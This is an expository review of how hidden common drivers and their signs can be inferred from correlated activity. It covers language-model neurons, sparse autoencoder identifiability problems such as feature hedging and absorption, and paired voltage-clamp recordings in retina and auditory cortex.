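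Many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated units. Each unit computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other sum. Changing the sign of that other sum's weights and of the unit's outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The sign of the unit's activation is therefore arbitrary, as it is for tanh units, and so is the sign of its correlation with another unit.

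### Neuroscience methods on systems with known wiring

Researchers have long wanted to test circuit-inference methods on systems whose circuits they already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They knew how all 3,510 of its transistors were wired. As the chip started up three video games, they treated each transistor's change from off to on as a spike.

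Most pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, but a model that treated 64 transistors as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the examples they showed had no direct role in it. They suspected that the tuning reflected different stages of the game, which would make the stage an unlabelled common driver.

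Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator. But for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for another it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that splits activity into a few shared components did better, because one component closely followed the chip's clock, a real common driver. They recognised the clock by comparing the components with 25 known signals from inside the chip.

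Lindsay proposed using artificial neural networks for such tests, since they resemble brains more closely than a microprocessor does. Experimenters also have full access to a network, so they can't blame a method's failure on an unrecorded region. Some methods don't carry over, however. Neurophysiologists study noise correlations, the correlations that remain after they subtract each neuron's average response to a stimulus. Most artificial networks give the same response to a stimulus every time, so they have no noise correlations unless the experimenter adds noise, and the result then depends on the kind of noise.

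Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated zebrafish larva that responds to moving stripes. They recorded 36 neural units for 400,000 one-millisecond steps and knew every connection. When they withheld the visual input, even the true circuit model predicted activity worse than a simple average did. When they included it, the circuit model's error fell to the limit of numerical precision. The visual input was a common driver, and leaving it out could make a wrong model look better than the true one.

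Recording the driver wasn't enough to find the right connections, though. Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model write and improve candidate models as code. The best one predicted activity accurately for familiar stimuli but did much worse on a new one. It relied on connections within a group of cells that had none, whereas the true circuit used input from an earlier group. When they gave the search a list of the existing connections, but not their strengths or signs, the best model recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition, and its error in effective connectivity was more than 30 times smaller. This is encouraging for inferring signs, but they had recorded every unit they were modelling as well as the sensory input.

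Attempts to reconstruct connections from activity have also had mixed results in simulated spiking networks. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026), reconstructed connection strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.86 for excitatory synapses and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) found that accuracy depended on the network's organisation and its pattern of activity. When most neurons fired together, direct and indirect influences were hard to distinguish, and the reconstructed wiring looked almost random.

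### Co-activation in language models

Several research teams now apply statistics from brain research to the units of language models. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, a method researchers also use on brain scans. They derived ten groups of neurons that were active together in one set of texts, then looked for similar groups in individual texts from another set. Two groups counted as similar if their overlap was more than 20% of their combined membership, so groups of equal size had to share more than a third of their neurons.

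Liu and colleagues concluded that language models contain functional networks similar to those in the human brain. GPT-2, the oldest and smallest of their three models, showed about 2,700 matches, but ChatGLM3-6B, the largest, showed only 19 across news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. The researchers think that larger models divide their functions more finely and that ten components were too few to capture this. That is possible, but unstable groups would also produce these numbers.

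Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched directly for unlabelled properties of the input. Their algorithm groups neurons and texts into modules at the same time, so that each module's neurons are strongly active on its texts, which are supposed to share an unknown topic. It measures activity by absolute value, which avoids the arbitrary signs of gated units but doesn't show whether a module's topic raises or lowers a neuron's activation.

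*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) makes a more modest claim. It compares the average correlation between neurons that respond to the same semantic role, such as who performs an action, with the average correlation between neurons that respond to different roles. The difference was small but grew in later layers.

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculated, for each text, the correlation between every pair of coordinates in a layer's hidden state, the list of numbers that the layer passes to the next. They then trained a small second network to estimate from these correlations how well the model would predict the text. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlations explained 91% of the variation in the model's performance, compared with about 40% for the activations themselves. Zheng and colleagues concluded that models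 develop consistent connection structures that are fundamental to their linguistic ability.

The prediction is impressive, but it provides little information about connections. The model's weights are the same for every text, so any difference between two sets of correlations comes from the texts. A property of the texts, such as repetitiveness, could affect both the correlations and the model's performance.

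The correlations also depend on the choice of coordinates. In a Qwen2.5 model, one could rotate the hidden state's coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the outputs, apart from rounding errors. A suitable rotation would make all the correlations in a given layer zero when measured over a whole collection of texts.

Zheng and colleagues found that nearly 40 "hub" coordinates were among the 50 most strongly correlated ones in every text. Setting the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer to zero reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by 45% to 70%, more than removing the most active coordinates did. The model clearly depends on those hubs, but setting a coordinate to zero removes its activity as well as its correlations, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the correlations.

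Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these difficulties in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, ignoring the sign. The gradient measures how much that log-probability would change per unit of activation. Reversing a neuron's sign or rescaling it changes its activation and gradient in ways that cancel, so the score stays the same.

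Shilov and colleagues then counted how often two neurons were both among the five highest-scoring in their layers. Raw counts would mostly reflect how often each neuron ranks in the top five. Two unrelated neurons that each do so for 10% of prompts would coincide about 100,000 times by chance, while two that each do so for 0.1% would coincide about ten times, so fifty coincidences would be remarkable for the second pair. The researchers therefore measured how far each count exceeded chance, and grouped neurons that were strongly linked.

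Finally, they tested the groups by switching neurons off on new prompts. After "an", one group promotes words that begin with a vowel. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". The neurons' common driver was an unlabelled property of the input, which became obvious once someone read the prompts.

Such groups explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction for 10.3% of new prompts. The other prompts may involve computations spread over too many neurons for this method, or groups it missed.

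## Correlated features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to estimate the directions of features in superposition. SAEs learn from a large collection of recorded activations, without changing the network, so as with factor analysis, we need to ask whether the data determine a single answer.

An SAE rebuilds each list of activations x as

x̂ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, also called atoms, and each has length 1. The code z lists the coefficients of the latents, and b is a constant. An encoder usually calculates the code in one step, z = σ(W(x − b)), where W holds learned weights and σ sets most entries to zero. In symbols, the training loss that Barez and colleagues give is the average of

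‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z1| + |z2| + …).

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of each code, sets the rest to zero, and minimises the squared error with no penalty term.

Squared error alone can't determine the dictionary D, for the same reason that covariances can't determine the rotation of factors. If Q is a rotation, the dictionary DQ and the code Qᵀz give the same reconstruction as D and z, because (DQ)(Qᵀz) = Dz. But a rotation usually turns a code with a few non-zero entries into one with many, so sparsity excludes most of the alternatives, though not always all.

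### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we already know the dictionary D. Two codes z and z′ produce the same reconstruction if D(z − z′) = 0. If each code has at most k non-zero entries, their difference has at most 2k. The code is therefore unique if every set of 2k atoms (columns of D) is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

With 768 dimensions and k = 40, 80 atoms can easily be linearly independent. But real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so nearly dependent atoms are also a problem. The simplest measure of near-dependence is coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. Two atoms 5 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.996, and replacing one with the other at a coefficient of 1 changes the reconstruction by only 0.09. An SAE with errors larger than that can't reliably distinguish them.

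Coherence compares only two atoms at a time. Three atoms in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have a coherence of just 0.5, yet they add up to zero. The restricted isometry property covers larger sets. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code with few enough non-zero entries. In plain terms, any small set of atoms must be nearly perpendicular to one another, so that the squared length of the reconstruction stays close to the sum of the squared coefficients. At δ = 0 the atoms in each such set are exactly perpendicular.

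This makes the code stable. Suppose the condition holds for codes with up to 2k non-zero entries, and that z and z′ both reconstruct x to within ε. Then Dz and Dz′ are at most 2ε apart, and

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the two codes can differ by at most 0.28.

Checking the condition directly is infeasible because it covers every set of 80 atoms, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses a weaker version that covers only combinations that occur in the data. For any two inputs in the data, the atoms of all latents active for either input must be nearly perpendicular to one another.

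### The near-identifiability theorem

The main theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* is about two SAEs trained separately on the same kind of data. If both satisfy the weaker condition and reconstruct practically every input with small error, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, apart from the order and signs of the latents. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

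The theorem also requires two assumptions about the codes. The first concerns which latents are active together. For example, every latent must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share, and no two latents may always be active together. The second is that when a given set of latents is active, their coefficients vary in every direction, not just along a line or a surface.

The second assumption was originally too weak. It required varied coefficients among inputs that activate the same latents in one SAE, but the proof needed them among inputs that also activate the same latents in the other. The researchers found the mistake after the paper was accepted, when they used GPT-6 Astra to help translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They repaired the proof with a stronger assumption. The computer-checked versions leave out the probabilities.

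The theorem doesn't show that the dictionary contains the network's true features, and its guarantee applies only to inputs like the training data. It is also not very informative for SAEs with realistic errors. A TopK SAE trained on a small language model, Pythia-160M, had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, or a typical error of about 0.4. With an error of that size, the bound above would allow the two codes to differ by 0.8 even if the atoms were perpendicular.

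A second theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. Its proof uses a dictionary with four atoms in one plane. For example, they could be

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms. It is also the sum of the last two, each multiplied by about 0.75. Both codes have two active latents and no error, so two TopK SAEs with this dictionary could reconstruct every input equally well while activating different latents. The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist, so experiments are needed to find out how often training produces something similar.

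### Features that always occur together

The assumption that no two latents always occur together is essential. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions f1 and f2, and whenever one is present with strength s, so is the other. The activation is then s f1 + s f2. An SAE can produce the same reconstruction with two latents, each with a coefficient of s, or with a single latent that points along f1 + f2 and has a coefficient of 1.41s. A sparsity penalty favors the single latent, because its coefficient is smaller than the two latents' total of 2s.

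Varying the two strengths separately doesn't necessarily help. If both features are always present, with strengths that vary independently between 1 and 2, every activation in the plane of f1 and f2 lies between the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), the last two atoms in the example above. Those two atoms can reconstruct every activation exactly without negative coefficients, and their coefficients add up to about 75% of the sum of the true strengths. A penalty on the coefficients would therefore favour these two mixtures over the two real features.

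Training for reconstruction and sparsity can separate the features only if the data include inputs where one is present without the other. Independent component analysis could separate them here because their strengths are independent and non-Gaussian, but that is an extra assumption about the features. Researchers could also write new inputs that contain only one of the features, if they already suspected what the features were.

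### Feature hedging in a one-latent model

Features that sometimes occur separately can still end up in the same latent if the SAE has too few latents to go round. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and data with two features. The features were perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and each had strength 1 when present. The first, f1, was present in 25% of the activations. The researchers varied how often f2 appeared with it:

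| Relation between the features | P(f2 given f1) | P(f2 without f1) | Direction of the single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f1 |
| f2 occurs only with f1 | 0.2 | 0 | f1 plus some f2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f1 plus some f2, unless the sparsity penalty is strong |
| Anticorrelated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f1 minus some f2 |

They call this mixing feature hedging. To see where it comes from, suppose the latent is active exactly when f1 is present. The SAE can then add one fixed amount of f2 to its reconstruction when the latent is on and another when it is off. The squared error is smallest when these amounts equal the average strength of f2 in the two situations, which are the two probabilities in the table. The constant b supplies the amount for "off", and the latent's direction supplies the difference,

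P(f2 given f1) − P(f2 without f1).

The difference is 0 for independent features and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 for the others. It equals the covariance of the two features divided by the variance of f1, so it has the same sign as their correlation. The independent case fits this account well because the trained latent contained only f1, and b contained f2 at a strength of 0.2.

When f2 occurred only with f1, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much f2 as f1, slightly more than the predicted ratio of 0.2. The encoder had also mixed in some f2, so the latent responded more strongly when both features were present. If the latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, the best ratio of f2 to f1 is 0.24. Although this direction doesn't match f1, it gives a better reconstruction than f1 alone, reducing the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.038.

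Chanin and colleagues also calculated the training loss for every mixture of the two features when f2 occurs only with f1. They first let f1 occur alone in 30% of activations and with f2 in 10%, then swapped these percentages. A mixture gave the lowest loss in both cases. Without a sparsity penalty, the best latent has 0.30 parts of f2 to one part of f1 in the first case and 0.85 parts in the second.

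A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only when the features had a weak positive correlation. In that case, a latent that contains some f2 also responds when f2 occurs alone, and these extra activations increase the penalty. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 left a latent with only f1. The mixing remained under the stronger penalty when f2 never occurred alone, because adding f2 then doesn't make the latent active more often. It also remained when the latent contained a negative amount of f2, which only weakens the latent's response.

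When the two features are anticorrelated, the latent points partly away from f2. This negative component comes entirely from how often the features occur together in the data. Nothing in the toy model uses f1 to suppress f2, although the latent's direction could suggest that. On different texts, the same network could yield a latent with a positive component.

### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested a consequence of hedging. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the existing latent. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, made a copy of each with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. They then compared the directions of the original latents in the two versions and measured how much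 of the difference lay along the new latents' directions. They subtracted the amount that lay along 64 random directions.

The result was positive for every SAE tested on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. It was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell as the number of latents grew, but was still above zero at 65,536. The average number of active latents mattered much less. SAEs with an absolute-value penalty showed less hedging than a variant of TopK, perhaps because the penalty removes some of the positive mixing, as in the toy model.

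The steep fall with width is good evidence for hedging. The small values for the widest SAEs are harder to interpret, because random directions are an easy baseline to exceed. A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The new latents and any changes in the old ones will probably both tend toward the high-variance directions, so they could overlap more than random directions would even without hedging.

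Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal in SAEs trained on language models, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss features and almost every feature is probably correlated with another. They suspect hedging is one reason SAEs do worse than simpler methods that use labelled examples.

### Feature absorption

With enough latents for both features, a different distortion called feature absorption can appear. It requires one feature that occurs only when a more general one does. For example, a latent that seems to represent cities in the United States might not activate for New York and Detroit, where more specific latents activate instead.

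Suppose again that f2 occurs only with f1. When both are present, an accurate code has two active latents, each with a coefficient of 1. If the second latent's direction is f1 + f2 instead of f2, that latent alone can reconstruct the activation with a coefficient of 1.41. The error is zero either way, but the code with one active latent is sparser. The first latent keeps the correct direction, but its encoder learns to switch it off whenever f2 is present.

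| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Latents for the two features | One | Two |
| Relation it needs | Any correlation | One feature implies the other |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | Similar in both | Different in each |
| Gets worse when the SAE is | Narrower | Wider |

Absorption can reverse the sign of a correlation. If f1 is present in 25% of activations and f2 in 5%, always with f1, the features have a correlation of 0.40. After complete absorption, the first latent is active in 20% of cases and the second in 5%, but never at the same time, so their correlation is −0.11. Someone who recorded only the latents would wrongly conclude that the two features exclude each other, even though f2 occurs only with f1.

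Reducing absorption can increase hedging. Matryoshka SAEs also have to reconstruct the activations from only the first few latents, then from progressively larger groups. This makes the first latents represent general features, which counteracts absorption. But each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it is more prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each group counts in training, though both problems remained.

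### Signed and non-negative codes

Most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients, which fixes the orientation of each latent by assumption. Reversing the signs of both an atom and its coefficient would leave the reconstruction unchanged, but the SAE can't use a negative coefficient. The restriction makes sense for a property that is usually absent and sometimes present, such as being a recipe. It resembles the assumption that a skewed driver has its long tail on the high side.

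An SAE with non-negative codes needs two latents to represent a concept with two opposite directions. Suppose a direction d represents grammatical gender, with positive values for masculine words, negative values for feminine ones and zero for everything else. One latent represents d and the other represents −d. The two are never active together, so if each is active for 10% of tokens, their correlation is −0.11. They look like mutually exclusive features, but they represent the positive and negative values of one variable.

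Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, traced the restriction to the way SAEs calculate their codes. A standard algorithm for finding a sparse code alternates between reducing the squared error and applying a rule that depends on the sparsity requirement. They showed that one round of this algorithm, starting from a code of zero, has the same form as an SAE's encoder. If the code may have at most k non-zero entries, none of them negative, the rule is TopK. If negative entries are allowed, the rule, which they named AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. From the values 3, −4, 1 and −0.5, with k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4.

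Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on four language models with between 70 million and 4 billion parameters. JumpReLU keeps every entry above a threshold. To illustrate a signed latent, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman". One AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

They then scored the SAEs at two layers of each model on six benchmark tasks, including finding latents that match known concepts, removing knowledge of a subject, and avoiding absorption. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied for best in one. It scored highest on every task at one layer of Qwen3-4B, but at other layers TopK or JumpReLU scored higher in some comparisons. Many of the differences were only 0.01 to 0.03, and the scores have no error bars.

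AbsTopK had its clearest advantage on a task that removes a misleading association. A classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The experimenters then switch off the latents for gender and measure how much the classifier improves on balanced data. AbsTopK scored highest in all eight settings. On one layer of Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 0.35 and TopK scored 0.26.

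Later results don't all agree with this. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that TopK did better than AbsTopK on the same kind of task, 0.381 against 0.330, for an SAE trained on Pythia-160M. The test is harder to interpret for a signed latent, because setting a TopK latent to zero means the concept is absent, but zero on a masculine–feminine latent is the midpoint between two opposites. AbsTopK also reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK in Pythia-160M and in DINOv2, an image network, whereas Zhu and colleagues had mostly found the opposite. Differences in training may explain this.

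Signed codes also bring back the sign ambiguity that non-negative codes remove. One training run might produce a latent that is positive for "man", and another might produce the same latent with its direction and coefficients reversed. This is harmless for a concept with two opposite ends, since either end can count as positive. But if a feature is only ever present or absent, researchers have to work out which sign means "present", for instance by checking which occurs more often.

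### Recovering the variables behind the data

The features discussed so far are directions that already exist in the network. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) asked the more basic question of when a network's activations preserve the variables that produced its inputs.

In this model, each input is an invertible, possibly highly nonlinear function of a list of hidden variables, s. A network learns to predict labels from the inputs. The log-odds between any two labels (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are a linear function of s. The labels depend on n′ independent combinations of the hidden variables, and the network's final layer has m units.

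The first theorem applies if m is at least n′. A perfectly trained network then matches the true label probabilities, so its log-odds are also linear in the hidden variables s. The network calculates those log-odds as a linear function of its activations, so the part of the activations that affects the labels must be a linear function of the hidden variables, even if the inputs depend nonlinearly on those variables. This recovers the variables only up to a linear map, so each unit can still respond to a mixture of several variables.

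If m is smaller than n′, recovery generally fails. The network can't match the label probabilities exactly, and Zhou and Klindt proved that its best solution is usually a nonlinear distortion of the hidden variables. They tested this with n′ = 8 and between 2 and 10 units. A nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one when there were fewer than eight units, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

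A third theorem gives conditions under which each unit represents exactly one hidden variable. It requires as many units as hidden variables, non-negative hidden variables with exponential distributions, non-negative activations, and pressure toward low energy, meaning a small average squared activation. Each unit's variance is fixed, so the network can't lower its energy by shrinking all its activations.

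A small example shows why non-negativity and energy are both necessary. Let s1 and s2 be independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1, and compare three units that all have variance 1:

| Activation | Mean | Energy | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| (s1 + s2)/√2 | 1.41 | 3 | No |
| (s1 − s2)/√2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The energy is the variance plus the squared mean. Adding two non-negative variables raises the mean, so the sum has more energy than a single variable. Subtracting them would give the least energy, but activations can't be negative, which rules it out. This also fixes the sign, because each activation has to rise with its variable. But the sign depends on assuming that the hidden variables are also non-negative. When Zhou and Klindt broke that assumption in their simulations, the units matched the variables much less closely.

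When all the assumptions held, units with non-negative outputs slowly came to match individual variables, while units without that restriction recovered only mixtures of the variables.

The last theorem is the most relevant to SAEs. It allows more hidden variables than units, provided that at most k variables are non-zero at a time and that the network's labels depend on them through a sufficiently varied set of combinations. As at the start of this section, any 2k directions must be linearly independent, so that each list of activations has exactly one explanation with at most k active variables.

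This only partly explains why SAEs work, although Zhou and Klindt take it as an explanation. The theorem concerns a perfectly trained classifier and a search for the sparsest code with known directions. An SAE also has to learn the directions, and its encoder doesn't perform that search. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a method trained on the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. A method that had to learn the dictionary from activations alone reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

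They also tested a prediction on real systems. If units recover shared variables, a unit that responds to one recognisable thing should have a close counterpart in another network. They scored how interpretable each unit was and found its highest absolute correlation with any unit in another network. The two measures were positively related for all twelve ordered pairs of four image networks, and more weakly for three language models. Between the visual cortices of two macaques, with 58 and 110 recorded neurons, the relation was 0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, neither of which was statistically significant. Even the stronger results may have a simpler explanation. A unit that responds to one conspicuous property of the images will correlate with any other unit that does the same, whether or not either network has recovered the full set of variables.

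### Agreement between training runs

The starting values and the order of the training data depend on a random seed. Training two SAEs with different seeds is therefore a practical test of identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* matched the atoms of each pair of SAEs by similarity and then compared both the dictionaries and the codes. These are the results for Pythia-160M, where every SAE had 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time:

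| SAE | Squared error | Average cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK, with a penalty on non-perpendicular atoms | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. An overlap of 0.40 means two TopK SAEs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. Two AbsTopK SAEs shared about 31. An average cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, so even the matched atoms were often quite different.

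No version improved on TopK in both reconstruction and stability. The SAE with the lowest error had the least similar dictionaries and the smallest overlap, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another run would find the same latents. The penalty on non-perpendicular atoms, recommended on theoretical grounds, reduced the overlap on Pythia-160M. On DINOv2, it raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59 but made the dictionaries slightly less similar.

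Two AbsTopK SAEs trained on artificial activations, generated from 4,096 random directions with known codes, learned nearly the same dictionary. The average cosine was 0.94, but the overlap between their active latents was only 0.49. When a slower algorithm searched for the best codes with the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91. The one-step encoder therefore caused most of the disagreement, and replacing it with a five-step encoder raised the overlap to nearly 1.

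TopK achieved an overlap of only 0.11 on the same data. But the comparison favours signed codes by design, because the true codes were negative as often as positive, and an SAE with non-negative codes would have needed 8,192 latents to represent them all. The five-step encoder's success didn't carry over to real activations, where it made the codes less stable. The researchers think the remaining difficulty lies mainly in the training process.

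Disagreement between seeds is good evidence that at least one of the SAEs has not found the network's own features. Agreement is weaker evidence that they all have. In the one-latent model where f2 occurs only with f1, the loss has a single lowest point, at a mixture of the two, so any seed that reaches it will produce the same mixed latent.

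## Direct measurement and intervention

The methods described so far infer a hidden driver from undisturbed activity. Experimenters can find its sign more directly by measuring a cell's excitatory and inhibitory inputs separately, before the cell combines them, or by changing the driver and seeing how the signals respond.

### Setting the driver from outside

In the two-signal model, suppose an experimenter sets the driver Z to 0 on some trials and to 1 on others, and nothing else changes. Setting Z to 1 instead of 0 then changes the average of X1 by a1 and the average of X2 by a2. The experiment therefore gives each loading separately, including its sign, whereas a covariance gives only the product a1 a2.

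The experiment also needs less data, because the effect it measures is proportional to one small loading rather than to a product of two or three. In the earlier example with loadings of 0.1, detecting the covariance took about 40,000 independent samples, and detecting the third cumulant took more than a million. If the experimenter raises Z by one standard deviation on half the trials, about 1,600 trials are enough to detect a1.

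Recording Z can reveal the sign too, but only if nothing else acts on both Z and the signal. Suppose an unrecorded variable U with variance 1 does act on both:

Z = 0.8 U + noise

X1 = 0.9 U − 0.3 Z + e1.

If Z has variance 1, its covariance with X1 is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42, so Z looks excitatory. But when the experimenter sets Z directly, U no longer influences it, and raising Z by 1 lowers X1 by 0.3.

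The response shows Z's total effect across all paths. In an earlier example, neuron 1 excited neuron 2 directly but also excited a third neuron that inhibited neuron 2 more strongly. Stimulating neuron 1 would make neuron 2 fire less, despite the excitatory connection. To measure the effect of that connection alone, the experimenter would also have to hold the third neuron's activity fixed.

In a nonlinear system, the sign of a driver's effect can depend on the state of the system. An inhibitory synapse pulls a cell's voltage towards a fixed value, say −80 millivolts, so it lowers the voltage of a cell at −50 and raises that of a cell at −90. An experiment on such a system shows the sign only for the conditions tested.

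In a brain, the experimenter has to find the driver and change it without disturbing other cells, which is often impossible. Measuring the input currents doesn't require finding the driver.

### Voltage clamp in paired recordings

A voltage clamp is an amplifier circuit that holds a cell's voltage constant and measures the current needed to do so. It can separate excitation from inhibition because each kind of synapse has its own reversal potential, the voltage at which no net current flows through its channels. If this is 0 millivolts for excitation and −80 for inhibition, the synaptic current at voltage V is

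I = gE V + gI (V + 80),

where gE and gI are the excitatory and inhibitory conductances, which measure how easily current flows through each kind of channel. At −80 millivolts the inhibitory term vanishes, leaving −80 gE. At 0 the excitatory term vanishes, leaving 80 gI. At −50, near many cells' resting voltage, the current is a mixture, −50 gE + 30 gI.

When two cells are both clamped at −80 mV, a positive covariance between their currents means that they share excitation, in the functional sense; when both are clamped at 0 mV, it means that they share inhibition. The experimenter knows the sign of the shared input from the kind of channel and doesn't need to infer it from the covariance.

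Khuc-Trong and Rieke (2008) used this method in *Origin of correlated activity between parasol retinal ganglion cells* to study why parasol cells in the primate retina fire together. Parasol cells are a type of ganglion cell, the cells that send the retina's output to the brain. Vidne, Ahmadian and colleagues report that, in experiments, neighbouring parasol cells shared strong synaptic input even when the stimulus didn't vary, so that shared input is noise rather than a common response to a changing stimulus.

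Such measurements can help researchers choose between statistical models when spikes alone may not distinguish them. The experiments had also found that direct coupling between parasol cells is weak. Earlier models of the cells' firing hadn't taken these findings into account. Vidne and colleagues built a model with common noise and applied it to more than 250 of these cells recorded at once.

A driver can also raise one cell's activity while lowering another's. *Signals and noise in an inhibitory interneuron diverge to control activity* (Murphy and Rieke, 2008) studies the circuit that carries signals from the rods in the mouse retina. ON ganglion cells respond when light increases and OFF cells when it decreases, and an inhibitory cell type called the AII drives nearby ON and OFF cells in opposite directions. In the two-signal model, the AII's loadings have opposite signs, so it contributes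 a negative covariance. An inhibitory cell therefore doesn't necessarily lower every signal it reaches.

Similarly, the clamp reveals the type of synapse that delivers the input, but not whether a source further upstream is excitatory or inhibitory. If a hidden cell excites an inhibitory neuron that contacts both recorded cells, the clamp shows shared inhibition, even though the hidden cell's synapses are excitatory.

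### Excitation and inhibition in auditory cortex

Graupner and Reyes, in *Synaptic Input Correlations Leading to Membrane Potential Decorrelation of Spontaneous Activity*, tested the idea that correlated excitation and inhibition cancel each other. They recorded simultaneously from pairs of neighbouring neurons in slices of mouse auditory cortex, which were bathed in a solution that increased spontaneous activity. A drug in the electrodes blocked the recorded cells' own spikes. They first injected steady currents to bring both cells to about −80, 0 or −50 millivolts, and let the voltages fluctuate around these levels.

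In one pair, the voltages had a correlation of 0.33 at −80 mV, where excitation dominated, and 0.37 at 0 mV, where inhibition dominated, but 0.18 at −50 mV, where both contributed. The correlation was higher than near rest in 15 of 17 pairs for excitation and in 12 of 16 for inhibition. Drugs that blocked synapses reduced the average excitatory correlation from 0.25 to 0.01 and the inhibitory one from 0.25 to 0.09, so most of the correlation came from synaptic input.

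Combining excitation and inhibition doesn't reduce a correlation by itself. Suppose that near rest they contribute equally to the variance of each cell's input, and that each has a correlation of 0.3 between the two cells. If excitation and inhibition are independent, the total inputs also have a correlation of 0.3. If instead excitation has a correlation of 0.2 with inhibition, both within a cell and between the cells, the correlation of the total inputs is

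(0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2) / (2 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.125.

Graupner and Reyes measured the relation between excitation and inhibition directly by clamping one cell at −80 mV to record its excitatory current and another at 0 mV to record its inhibitory current. The two currents had an average correlation of −0.057. Because they flow in opposite directions, the negative sign means that excitation and inhibition tended to increase together. Inhibition lagged slightly behind excitation in most pairs.

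This is good evidence that the two are related, but the measured correlation looks too small to explain all of the reduction near rest. In the calculation above, replacing 0.2 with 0.06 would lower the correlation only from 0.3 to about 0.26. Imperfect clamping might account for the difference. The amplifier controls the voltage at the cell body but not far out on the branches, where many synapses lie, so some inhibition contaminates the excitatory recordings and vice versa. In simulated neurons with realistic branches, imperfect clamping reduced the measured correlations by a factor of 8.2 at −80 millivolts, 3.1 at 0 and only 1.8 near rest. If the real cells behaved similarly, their inputs were more strongly correlated than measured, and there was more cancellation.

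The cancellation also varied over time. For the results above, Graupner and Reyes excluded brief episodes of intense activity. During these episodes, excitatory inputs grew more than inhibitory ones, and 9 of 31 pairs had correlations above 0.5 near rest. If the excitatory fluctuations in the calculation are three times as large as the inhibitory ones, the correlation rises from 0.125 to about 0.20 with the underlying correlations unchanged.

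In separate recordings of 39 pairs of cells, the median correlation between spike counts was 0.017. The cells fired only about once every two seconds, which Graupner and Reyes acknowledge may have contributed to the weak correlation.

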